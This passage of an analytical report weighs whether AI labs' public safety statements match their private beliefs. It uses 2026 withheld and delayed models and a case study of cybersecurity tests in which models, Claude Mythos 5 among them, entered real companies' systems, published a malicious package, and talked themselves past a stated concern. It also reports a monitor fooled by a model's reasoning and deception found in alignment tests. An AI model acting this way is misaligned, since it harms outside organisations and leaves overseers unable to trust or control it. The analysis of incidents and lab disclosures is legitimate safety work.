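Anthropic's restriction also has other possible explanations. Withholding Mythos brought enormous publicity, and the model may have been too expensive to run for everybody, given that Anthropic planned to charge $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also expected to give up little by waiting, because it thought other companies would need six to 18 months to match Mythos. The UK result for GPT-5.5 came about three weeks later. From then on, withholding Mythos meant losing customers to a comparable product, so continuing to restrict it in May would ordinarily be better evidence of real concern than the original decision. That inference is weaker, however,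 because Axios also noted a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access.

The labs' policies soon became more alike, and their disagreement in April, which had seemed sharp, was partly about a nine-week delay in public release. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passes requests for help with hacking to an older model. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), a Reuters story, noted that wider sales could help the company keep its momentum before its stock listing. On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two labs as converging on selective access. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, much as OpenAI had done in May. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to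 release models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, so it was following its stated plan as well as its commercial interest.

After June, access is weak evidence of what either lab believed, because the government was making some of the decisions. OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on June 22 that scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) points out that OpenAI could go ahead while export controls still held back Anthropic's models.

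### Shelved and delayed models

A decision that follows directly from a test is better evidence of how a lab privately reads that test than a general habit of caution is. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI lost some weeks of sales before GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

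A lab that privately regarded such tests as artificial would have been less likely to accept that loss. But it might still have shelved the model, because an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and OpenAI was already facing questions from the Federal Trade Commission. If a lab that believed the tests would have shelved the model 60% of the time and one that didn't would have shelved it 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2.

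On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now runs, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate may be this low partly because smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

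The delay may have been a substantial sacrifice for Anthropic even if the world gained only two or three days of benefit. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead is less than a month, six weeks could hand that lead to a rival. But the small benefit makes the delay weaker evidence of concern, because a worried lab loses nearly as much on balance as a calm one when a delay prevents almost no harm. The delay is better evidence if Anthropic's leaders expect much more benefit from the security and alignment work than from the later date, as they may.

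The Chinese lab Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability instead of time. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The change is consistent with sincere concern about misuse, because Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights and users can strip many other safeguards from an open model. But few customers would miss the lost ability, and a Chinese lab hoping to avoid foreign bans would have had reason to make the same change.

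### Loosened pledges

By contrast, Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause unilaterally, in February 2026, seems to be evidence of strategy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called it "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" and said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". She may be right about the motive. Anthropic had many investors and business customers to reassure, and the main drawback was criticism from people who already doubted the company.

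But a lab whose leaders thought the danger remote would have had little reason to drop the pledge. They would have expected never to have to pause, so they could have kept the promise and the goodwill without giving anything up. Dropping it suggests that they thought the conditions for a pause might soon arrive, or that a faulty test might trigger one. This is slight evidence that they took the danger seriously, and also evidence that they weren't willing to stop alone. They may have become more pessimistic about whether rivals would stop too.

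*Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic withheld Mythos and called for an industry slowdown within a few months of loosening its pledge. Anyone who had judged the company's intentions from the loosened pledge alone would have failed to predict either decision. The six-week delay in November is also more informative because Anthropic could by then have carried on training without breaking a promise.

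The table rates how well each kind of evidence separates a lab that believes its public reading from one that doesn't. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Evidence | Date | Cost to the lab | Main rival explanation | How well it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at 3.4% of four labs | March 2026 | Salaries | Recruitment and legal duties | Poorly, except for xAI |
| Resignations of Kokotajlo and Coxon | April 2024, September 2026 | Mostly fell on the employee | Some employee will always object | Well for the person, poorly for the lab |
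| OpenAI's undelivered 20% of compute | 2023–24 | None to promise, chips to deliver | Demand for ChatGPT | Slightly |
| Anthropic's donation | February 2026 | $20 million | Rules that burden rivals | Poorly |
| Anthropic's loosened pledge | February 2026 | Criticism | Rivals would not pause | Slightly |
| Withholding Mythos | April 2026 | Nine weeks of general sales | Publicity, running costs | Moderately |
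| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Some weeks of sales | An unreliable product | Moderately |
| Kimi's missing cyberattack data | October 2026 | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Fear of foreign bans | Slightly |
| Anthropic's training delay | November 2026 | At least six weeks | Reputation for caution | Moderately |

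## How three labs described the same kind of test failure

Labs' public readings are hard to compare because labs rarely have the same event to describe. In the summer of 2026, three labs had similar events to describe. Within a week, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that a model under cybersecurity testing had entered a real company's systems. All three had been using test environments that were run by the same contractor, Irregular, and mistakenly had internet access. Google later confirmed similar incidents.

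### What went wrong at Irregular

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into simulated machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the models' instructions ruled out internet access. Irregular had also given one fictional target the name of a real business, so a model searching for its target could find the real business. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular attributed the overlap to human error.

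OpenAI's Hugging Face breach in July had a different cause. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), OpenAI's agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, whereas at Irregular a route to the internet was already open.

Even the Irregular incidents differed. The closest match across the labs is the name mix-up, which affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, an OpenAI model and Google's Gemini. But Anthropic's most serious case had no known counterpart at the other labs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it. If Anthropic used stronger language than its rivals, that may be partly because it had a worse incident to describe.

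### The first accounts

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misunderstanding with Irregular. It judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model in a test. Anthropic wrote that both sides could have caught the problem, and that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

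On August 4, OpenAI (2026) attributed its incident to a misconfigured test environment and a coincidence of names, and didn't use the word "misalignment". It relied on Irregular's investigation for part of its account and promised to review its approach to outside testing.

Meta confirmed its incident after The Information reported it. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes the central line of Meta's statement to CNN, which blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". NPR's Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

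| | Anthropic, July 30 | OpenAI, August 4 | Meta, August 5 | Google, September 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it came out | The lab's own review | The lab's own post, after Irregular notified it | Press report | Press inquiry |
| Stated cause | Misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access | Misconfiguration and a shared name | Misconfiguration by Irregular | "Mistaken identity" |
| Responsibility | Shared | Irregular's environment, with a promise to review its own practices | Irregular | Testing partner changed its processes |
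| Misalignment? | Mostly not | Word not used | Not mentioned in the lines CNN quoted | No |
| Rivals | Four contrasts with OpenAI | Mentions related incidents at other labs | "Similar" to other companies' cases | None in its quoted statements |

In that first week, the three labs hardly disagreed about the cause. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because they used the same contractor and each had a reason to prefer an explanation that left its model looking sound. They differed more over blame. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. That fits Anthropic's version better than Meta's.

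Blaming a test failure on the set-up may reassure customers about the model, but it may also give legislators a reason to regulate how labs test it. A Senate letter to Meta, released by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards and disclosure duties.

Anthropic also compared itself with OpenAI at some length. It wrote that it had found the incidents through its own review, that its models had used an open path instead of breaking out, that the failure was mainly operational, and that its most recent model had stopped when it realized the target was real. Horne (2026) repeated the point about the open path the next day in the opening summary of *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*.

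### Anthropic's second account

On September 9, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned. It had widened its search from 141,006 test runs to about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, but it changed its reading mainly because it had studied the original three more closely. Anthropic identified two faults: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It also wrote that it should not have relied only on Claude's stated beliefs to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

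Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic had inferred from this that a false belief explained its actions. To check this, researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its steps.

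The researchers also used *resampling*: they returned to a point in the transcript, edited what the model sees and ran it again many times. When they added stronger signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went beyond the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. If a mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, correcting that belief should have changed the behaviour. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet made the model abandon its original route every time.

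Interpretability tools gave weaker support. They picked up a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 steps in which Mythos 5 called it simulated. Such tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treated the result as inconclusive on its own.

Resampling also undermined the praise for the most recent model. When researchers replayed the point where it had recognized a real company and stopped, it stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, but the good behavior in its best example now appeared to be largely due to chance.

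The results for Opus 4.7 were milder. It had recognized that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which it engaged with the company's site fell from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading the site rather than tampering with it.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise to compare models. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic presented this as an improvement. The newer models did do better than Mythos 5, but on this test they only returned to the range of the Claude models before it, which scored between 21% (Opus 4.6) and 39% (Opus 4.8). The absolute rates are also uncertain, because an automated tester was trying to provoke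 bad behaviour and the models were correct when they concluded that the exercise was fake.

### New evidence or a convenient first account?

Anthropic may have changed its reading because it learned more. It may also have started with a reading that suited it and dropped that reading when it became hard to defend. These explanations predict somewhat different things about the timing of the change, the details that changed and how much the company criticized itself.

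The timing fits both a sincere change of view and a strategic one. If new evidence changed Anthropic's view, the second account should come after the experiments and replace a hurried first judgement. Anthropic began its review on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day and published six days after that. The second account came 41 days later and reported experiments that would have been hard to finish in a week. If Anthropic chose the first account because it was convenient, that account should appear while attention is greatest, with a correction once attention has faded or an outsider is about to look. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate. But in July it had already announced that it was talking to METR about a review and had promised to release the Mythos 5 transcript, and a company that knew its account was misleading would have had good reason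 not to do either.

The details are less favourable to Anthropic. If new evidence fully explained its change of reading, the reading should have changed only where the later experiments found something new. That is roughly true of the research model, but not of Opus 4.7. The July post already reported that Opus 4.7 had recognized the real system in all four of its runs and stopped in none of them. The later experiments were fairly favourable to it, since it usually backed off when told it lacked permission, yet Anthropic judged it more harshly than before. The July post also reported that Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay" and had then talked itself out of the worry, so a reader could already have called that misaligned on July 30.

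Part of the change was in what Anthropic counted as misalignment. In July it wrote that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it seems to have given that fact the most weight. In September it still found no goals beyond the assigned task, but it also considered whether the model had weighed the evidence fairly and acted with care. The broader standard is sensible, but no experimental result made it necessary.

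The July comparison with OpenAI is the best evidence that Anthropic's account was a convenient one. Haste can explain why a lab misjudged its own model, but not why it published four favourable contrasts with a competitor before finishing its analysis. By September, the contrasts over the operational cause and the model that stopped no longer stood in their original form. The other two, over the open path and the proactive review, still stood, although the review had missed an incident. That month, Anthropic also reported that none of its current models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, so it hadn't entirely given up the comparison.

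Anthropic conceded more than outsiders could have found out for themselves, which a lab protecting a convenient story would not be expected to do. It disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without some early exercises designed to teach a model to respect limits and accept failure. Employees had found that version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It also disclosed that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

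A small correction supports the same conclusion. The day after publication, Anthropic fixed two errors that had made the incidents look worse than they were, one about how long the package had been online and the other about how many systems the research model had entered. Someone mainly trying to minimize the damage would probably have caught these errors before publishing.

What Anthropic wrote in September could still be read as self-serving. The company twice cited its findings as a reason to support slower AI development, a policy it was already promoting, and it maintained that the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. But if blaming the set-up and blaming the model both count as self-serving, that reading would have fitted whatever Anthropic wrote.

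The evidence partly cancels out, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a report as self-critical as September's had a 40% chance of appearing if the July account was honest but rushed, and a 10% chance if Anthropic knew the account was misleading. Suppose the July comparison with OpenAI had a 30% chance of appearing if the account was honest and a 60% chance if Anthropic knew it was misleading. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives 4 × 0.5 = 2, so someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely would end up about 67% confident that the July account was honest.

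Motivated belief probably fits best, and it is compatible with honesty in that sense. Researchers under time pressure had an explanation that cleared their model and matched what the model had written. They could have accepted it sincerely but too easily, then rejected it after testing it properly.

### Why the labs' accounts differ

The labs' accounts diverged only in September. Anthropic's first account resembles the only accounts that OpenAI and Meta gave. Of the four labs, only Anthropic seems to have published experiments on why its models behaved as they did at Irregular. We would expect this pattern if each lab's wording reflects how much it investigated. If OpenAI and Meta had done the same work, they might have reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, or they might have found that their models were just confused.

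OpenAI wrote that its model had mistaken the real site for part of the simulated environment. Anthropic later regretted making this kind of claim about what a model believed. OpenAI published its claim five weeks before Anthropic's retraction, so OpenAI had less reason to doubt the claim at the time.

Google had more warning, since it confirmed its three incidents nine days after Anthropic's second report. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, also said that Gemini had thought the websites were part of the test. She added that "the model acted appropriately", as Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) relays from The Verge.

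Google may have had better facts to report, because it says Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognized a real company. If Gemini stopped as rarely as Anthropic's research model did on resampling, it would stop in all three cases only about once in 6,000 tries. Gemini probably has a stronger tendency to stop, provided the three cases were independent and Google hasn't overlooked others. However, Gemini had already gained access by the time it stopped.

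The two companies may also have meant different things by "misalignment". If Google uses the word only for a model that pursues its own aims, then Anthropic agreed with Google in its September report that this didn't happen. The UK's AI Security Institute defines misalignment more broadly, by whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given (AISI 2026). Two labs could therefore agree on every event in a transcript and still disagree about whether it shows misalignment.

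According to Bot Mutiny, Google said it had not disclosed the incidents because it didn't consider them misalignment. Sabin reports that Irregular had notified all the relevant labs in late July, so Google apparently kept quiet for about seven weeks after learning of the problem. A lab that discloses only what it classes as misalignment has an incentive to define the word narrowly. In July, Anthropic had also judged its incidents to be mainly operational but published them anyway, which shows that the classification didn't require silence.

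Meta's case leaves the least to analyse. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported from unnamed sources that the model had changed the other company's internal systems, a detail missing from the lines CNN quoted. Lawyers would advise a short statement blaming a contractor whether or not Meta's leaders were alarmed, so the statement reveals very little about what those leaders privately believed.

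### Outside investigations

In a separate incident, a lab and an outside organization could both interpret the same transcripts. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute was running its own tests with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses on October 23.

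Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested. This looks like an honest disagreement over what a test measures. Better training is the more flattering explanation for a lab, but Anthropic had itself warned in September that its simulations might not predict real-world behaviour.

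noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR spent six unpaid days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach and published its findings on August 26. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, which is another reason not to assume that a model's written record is accurate.

Anthropic offered METR more time for its four incidents, an initial eight weeks that the two sides could extend. By early December METR had published no findings on the incidents, possibly just because it had asked for an extension. The risk-report review by Jurkovic and colleagues and METR's November assessment were separate projects.

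The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. METR could therefore ask the people who worked on the July account whether any of them already doubted it, which outsiders can't learn by comparing the two posts.

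## Measuring how far apart labs really are

METR can ask Anthropic's staff what they believed in July, but nobody has that kind of access to every lab at once. Anyone who wants to know whether the labs' private beliefs are moving further apart has to rely mostly on their public statements.

### One gap, several causes

Suppose an outsider scores each lab's statements from 0 (no concern) to 100 (extreme alarm), and imagines each lab's private belief on the same scale. For any two labs,

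gap in statements = gap in beliefs + gap in slant + noise

*Slant* is how much more alarmed a lab sounds than it is, and is negative when the lab sounds calmer. Noise covers accidental effects, such as those of a press officer's hurried wording or a reporter's choice of quotation.

If Lab A's statements score 70 and Lab B's score 40, the labs may hold beliefs 30 points apart and report them faithfully. They may also agree completely, with Lab A adding 15 points and Lab B subtracting 15. Lab B could even be 10 points more worried than Lab A, if Lab A's slant is 40 points higher than Lab B's. Averaging a hundred statements would remove most of the noise, but it wouldn't separate belief from slant, because both persist from one statement to the next.

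A widening gap between labs' public statements also doesn't prove that they are polarizing, which would mean their beliefs are moving apart. If the gap grows from 10 points to 30 over a year, the labs' beliefs may have diverged, or one lab may have gained investors who prefer a different message.

Differences in vocabulary, such as how broadly each lab uses the word "misalignment", also count as slant here, even when nobody means to mislead.

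### Separating belief from slant

When a lab describes the same result to two audiences at about the same time, its belief stays fixed, so the difference between the descriptions comes from slant and noise. If Lab A's description scores 70 before legislators and 50 before investors, the lab's slant differs by 20 points, ignoring noise. Its belief could still be 70, 50 or, if it exaggerates to everyone, 40. A statement it made where it had little to gain, perhaps in a confidential report to a testing institute, would give a rough baseline for its belief.

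The statements to the two audiences must also be about the same subject. Altman's two Axios interviews don't meet this condition, because one was about future models and the other was about startups.

It can also help to compare labs when one lab's incentives change but the evidence doesn't. Suppose Lab A files for a stock listing, Lab B doesn't, and nobody learns anything new about a test that both failed last year. The score for Lab A's description of the test falls from 60 to 45, and the score for Lab B's falls from 40 to 38. If Lab A's score would have fallen by the same two points without the filing, the filing explains the other 13.

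Real events rarely change a lab's incentives without also changing its evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, filed for their listings in the same two weeks in which they released new flagship models. A listing might also change what a lab's leaders sincerely believe, and this method would wrongly count that motivated belief as slant.

A private measure of belief would be the most useful. If the two labs' sealed answers were 60 and 50, their beliefs would differ by 10 points, and slant and noise would account for the other 20 points of the 30-point gap between their public answers.

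### What labs leave out

All of this assumes that the statements are a fair sample of what each lab thinks, but labs choose which results to discuss. Suppose two labs privately agree about ten results, rating five as alarming, at 80, and five as reassuring, at 20. Lab A comments on four of the alarming results and one of the reassuring ones, so its statements average 68. Lab B does the reverse and averages 32. The gap is 36 points, even though the labs agree about all ten results and every statement is honest.

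Comparing only the results that both labs discussed would remove this distortion but might add another, because those are often incidents that reporters forced both labs to talk about. A better method would be to list the shared results in advance and record each lab's silences along with its statements.

Labs also choose who speaks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own analysis of the shutdown tests, while a vice president of security engineering gave Google's account of the Gemini break-ins. A lab that lets its most worried researchers post freely will sound more alarmed than one that sends every question to the press office, even if their staffs hold the same range of views. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have made it sound less alarmed by keeping critics quiet.

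### What political scientists found about partisans

Political scientists have studied a similar problem among supporters of political parties for two decades. In a 1988 survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved under President Reagan, a Republican, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. The Democrats may have been misinformed, or they may not have wanted to give Reagan credit. Giving an answer that shows loyalty to a side instead of what one believes is called *expressive responding*.

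Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias in surveys. In nationally representative surveys in 2004 and 2008, they asked about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and offered some respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured bias as the share of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's party minus the share that erred against it. In 2008 they also told some respondents that accurate answers were really important, which reduced bias about as much as money did.

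In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) ran similar experiments but measured the gap between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's answer as a percentage of the scale. Asking people to answer accurately did not significantly change the gap, but rewarding them did.

| Experiment | Reward or appeal | Bias or gap without it | With it |
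|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, both surveys | $1 or $2 per correct answer | 11.5 | 6.1 |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 only | Appeal for accuracy | 9.9 | 3.4 |
| Bullock and colleagues, first experiment | Entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Bullock and colleagues, second experiment | Payment for correct answers | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| Bullock and colleagues, second experiment | Payment for correct answers and for "don't know" | 14.5 | 2.8 |

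Payment may stop people from saying things they know to be false, but it may also make them think harder or admit that they were guessing. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, think guessing matters most. They asked 1,253 people nine politically charged questions, such as where Barack Obama was born. In a format typical of commercial polls, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. When the researchers discouraged guessing and offered a "don't know" option, the gap fell to 21 points. The remaining gap fell by about half when they counted only correct answers that people were confident about.

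A lab that has to comment on an incident within days may fill the gaps in its knowledge with a convenient guess. Labs get little credit for saying they don't know yet. If guessing were the main cause of their disagreements, their statements should start far apart and converge as they investigate. Instead, the accounts of the Irregular incidents started out similar and diverged once Anthropic had looked more closely.

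### How much of the partisan gap is sincere

Other researchers doubt that many people misreport their beliefs about the questions that matter most to them. In *Telling The Truth About Believing The Lies?*, Berinsky (2018) ran several experiments to discourage expressive responding when asking Republicans whether Obama is a Muslim and Democrats whether people in the federal government knew about the 9/11 attacks in advance. None had a detectable effect, which suggests that most people who endorsed these rumours believed them.

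Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, point out that the payment experiments mostly used questions on which the parties were only mildly divided. When Prior and colleagues mentioned President Bush in the question, the effect of their incentives fell by about half and was no longer distinguishable from zero, though the drop could have been due to chance. Labs are most likely to disagree sharply about results that affect their launches or reputations, so experiments using mildly divisive questions may be a poor guide to those disagreements.

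Malka and Adelman also argue that private beliefs matter less than one might think, because partisans use facts to justify loyalties they already have, and find another justification if they lose one. A lab leader might similarly concede in private that a test had revealed a real flaw, but launch anyway because a rival's model is worse. A regulator could then measure the leader's belief perfectly and still predict the launch decision badly.

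Graham (2026), in *Partisan Expressive Responding*, reanalysed the raw data from 44 American studies. On average, the techniques for reducing expressive responding shrank the gap between the parties by a quarter, from about 19% of the scale to 14%. Paying for correct answers shrank it by about a third. Most of the gap remained, though some of the remainder could still be insincere if the techniques were too weak. Strong partisans showed no clear sign of responding more expressively than weak ones, although both leading explanations predict they would.

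A more recent experiment, *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026), found a much larger effect. It asked Americans to forecast inflation before and after the 2024 presidential election. Among people paid a flat fee, the average Democrat's forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% when a Republican took office, while the average Republican's fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Offering people up to $10 for accuracy, paid a year later, reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%. But another study by Graham, reported in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025), suggests that partisan views of the economy after the same election may have been sincere. Both findings could be right, since asking how the economy is doing is vaguer than asking for next year's inflation rate.

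These percentages can't be applied directly to labs. A lab may gain or lose billions of dollars, while a survey respondent gets only a moment's satisfaction from a loyal answer. But a lab, unlike a survey respondent, has researchers of its own who can contradict it. The results range from no detectable effect to a reduction of about 80%, which is a good reason not to rely on a single method or question.

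### When beliefs show up in behaviour

Economists have also checked whether partisans act on what they say. Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023), in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, found that people's stated expectations for the economy shifted sharply after the 2008 and 2016 elections, depending on whether their party had won. Administrative data showed no effect on household spending, which looks like evidence that people didn't mean what they said.

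*Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice* (Meeuwis, Parker and colleagues, 2022) examined the investments of millions of households after the 2016 election. Likely Republicans moved money into shares, while likely Democrats moved it into safer assets. The paper tried to rule out other explanations, such as differences in wealth and local industry, and concluded that the two groups had interpreted the same public information using different models of the world.

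The two studies are compatible. A household's spending depends mostly on its own income and bills, so a sincere change in its view of the national economy might barely affect what it spends. The amount it holds in shares depends much more directly on that view. A small fraction of investors also accounted for the changes in portfolios, so most people in both studies may not have changed their behavior.

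For labs, this suggests looking for decisions that depend mainly on one particular belief. A lab's total budget is like household spending, because customers and competitors determine most of it. Whether the lab lets a model edit its own code unsupervised the week after a sabotage test is closer to a portfolio choice. Even that decision might reflect the views of the few people who control access to the code rather than the chief executive's.

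### Scoring what companies write

Software can score far more statements than a person could read. Julia Bingler and colleagues built a *cheap talk index* for corporate climate reports, which they describe in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk* (2024). They trained a language model to find paragraphs about climate commitments and judge whether each was specific. The index is

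vague commitment paragraphs / all commitment paragraphs

A company with 20 such paragraphs, 12 of them vague, scores 0.6. Among the large companies in the MSCI World share index, those with more cheap talk tended to have faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage. Companies that supported voluntary disclosure schemes had more cheap talk, while those that investors had pressed directly about climate had less.

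A similar index for AI labs would be easy to build but hard to interpret. Bingler and colleagues could compare words with emissions, but nobody has a comparable record of what lab leaders privately believe. The index also uses "cheap talk" more narrowly than economists do, since it covers only vague promises, and precise ones can be just as unenforceable. A lab could improve its score by adding a dozen specific but trivial commitments. A lab that was honestly unsure about a test would sound vague, so the index might penalize candour.

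A simpler approach is to record which risks companies mention. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, coded the public documents of large companies against a list of 24 AI risks, using a language model and then human reviewers. Of the world's 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of these risks. Of the 13 companies in that group of 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment. Companies were no more likely to mention the risks that a panel of 272 experts considered most severe than the others.

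Discrimination is a familiar legal risk that a company's lawyers would expect to see in a report, whatever its leaders think of it, so it would be a mistake to infer that 11 of the 13 developers privately believe in misalignment less than in discrimination. The study also sampled listed companies, which left out OpenAI and Anthropic, and it counted a sentence the same as a detailed analysis. Saeri and colleagues say that acknowledging a risk doesn't show that a company is doing anything about it. Their data are much better suited to tracking which risks companies leave out, and would show, for instance, whether developers start to mention misalignment after a law requires it.

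### What private records revealed later

Private records sometimes become public years later, and they can show how far a company's statements were from what its staff believed. The best-known example is from the oil industry. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) compared the company's research papers and internal documents with its paid editorials in the *New York Times*. They found that 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the paid editorials did, while 81% expressed doubt.

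ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous". It later objected more specifically that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999 and that Mobil had placed the earlier editorials. The comparison is supposed to hold belief fixed and vary only the audience, so if the private documents came from one company and the public ones from the other, the difference might partly reflect a disagreement between the two. Supran and Oreskes replied in 2020 with a larger analysis that treated the companies separately, and concluded that each had misled the public.

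An AI lab's records would be harder to interpret than ExxonMobil's. Scientists were already converging on an answer about the climate during the period Supran and Oreskes studied, so it made sense to ask whether the company had accepted it. Experts don't agree on what a sabotage test shows. A lab's internal documents would probably contain several opinions, so an outsider could find a memo to support almost any account of what the lab really thought.

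The closest thing so far to a record of labs' private views is the correspondence released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Three months earlier, Altman had written on his public blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The match between his private and public statements is evidence that he was sincere, but it is weaker than it looks because he was writing to a potential funder known to fear AI.

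In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI launched with a promise to share its work, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, partly because an unscrupulous group might use published research to build something unsafe. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup". So at least part of OpenAI's public position was strategic, and its founders were privately more worried about the dangers of openness than their announcement suggested.

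None of those emails interprets a particular safety test. Each side in the lawsuit also chose to publish the emails that helped its case. Private records are valuable for checking past statements, but they become public too late to help anyone judge current ones.

### What staff say

Employees can speak sooner. On July 28, 2026, staff at several labs published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, includes 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026) described the statement in *Open letters about AI development*.

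It is tempting to read those counts as a ranking of how worried each lab is. But suppose two labs each have 5,000 employees and 40% of the staff at both are worried. At the lab whose chief executive has signed, a quarter of the worried staff sign too, which makes 500. At the lab whose chief executive mocks such warnings, only 3% of them sign, which makes 60. Those totals are close to the real ones for Anthropic and Meta, though the staff of the two imaginary labs are equally worried. (The real labs also differ in size, and Google and Meta employ many people who have little to do with AI.)

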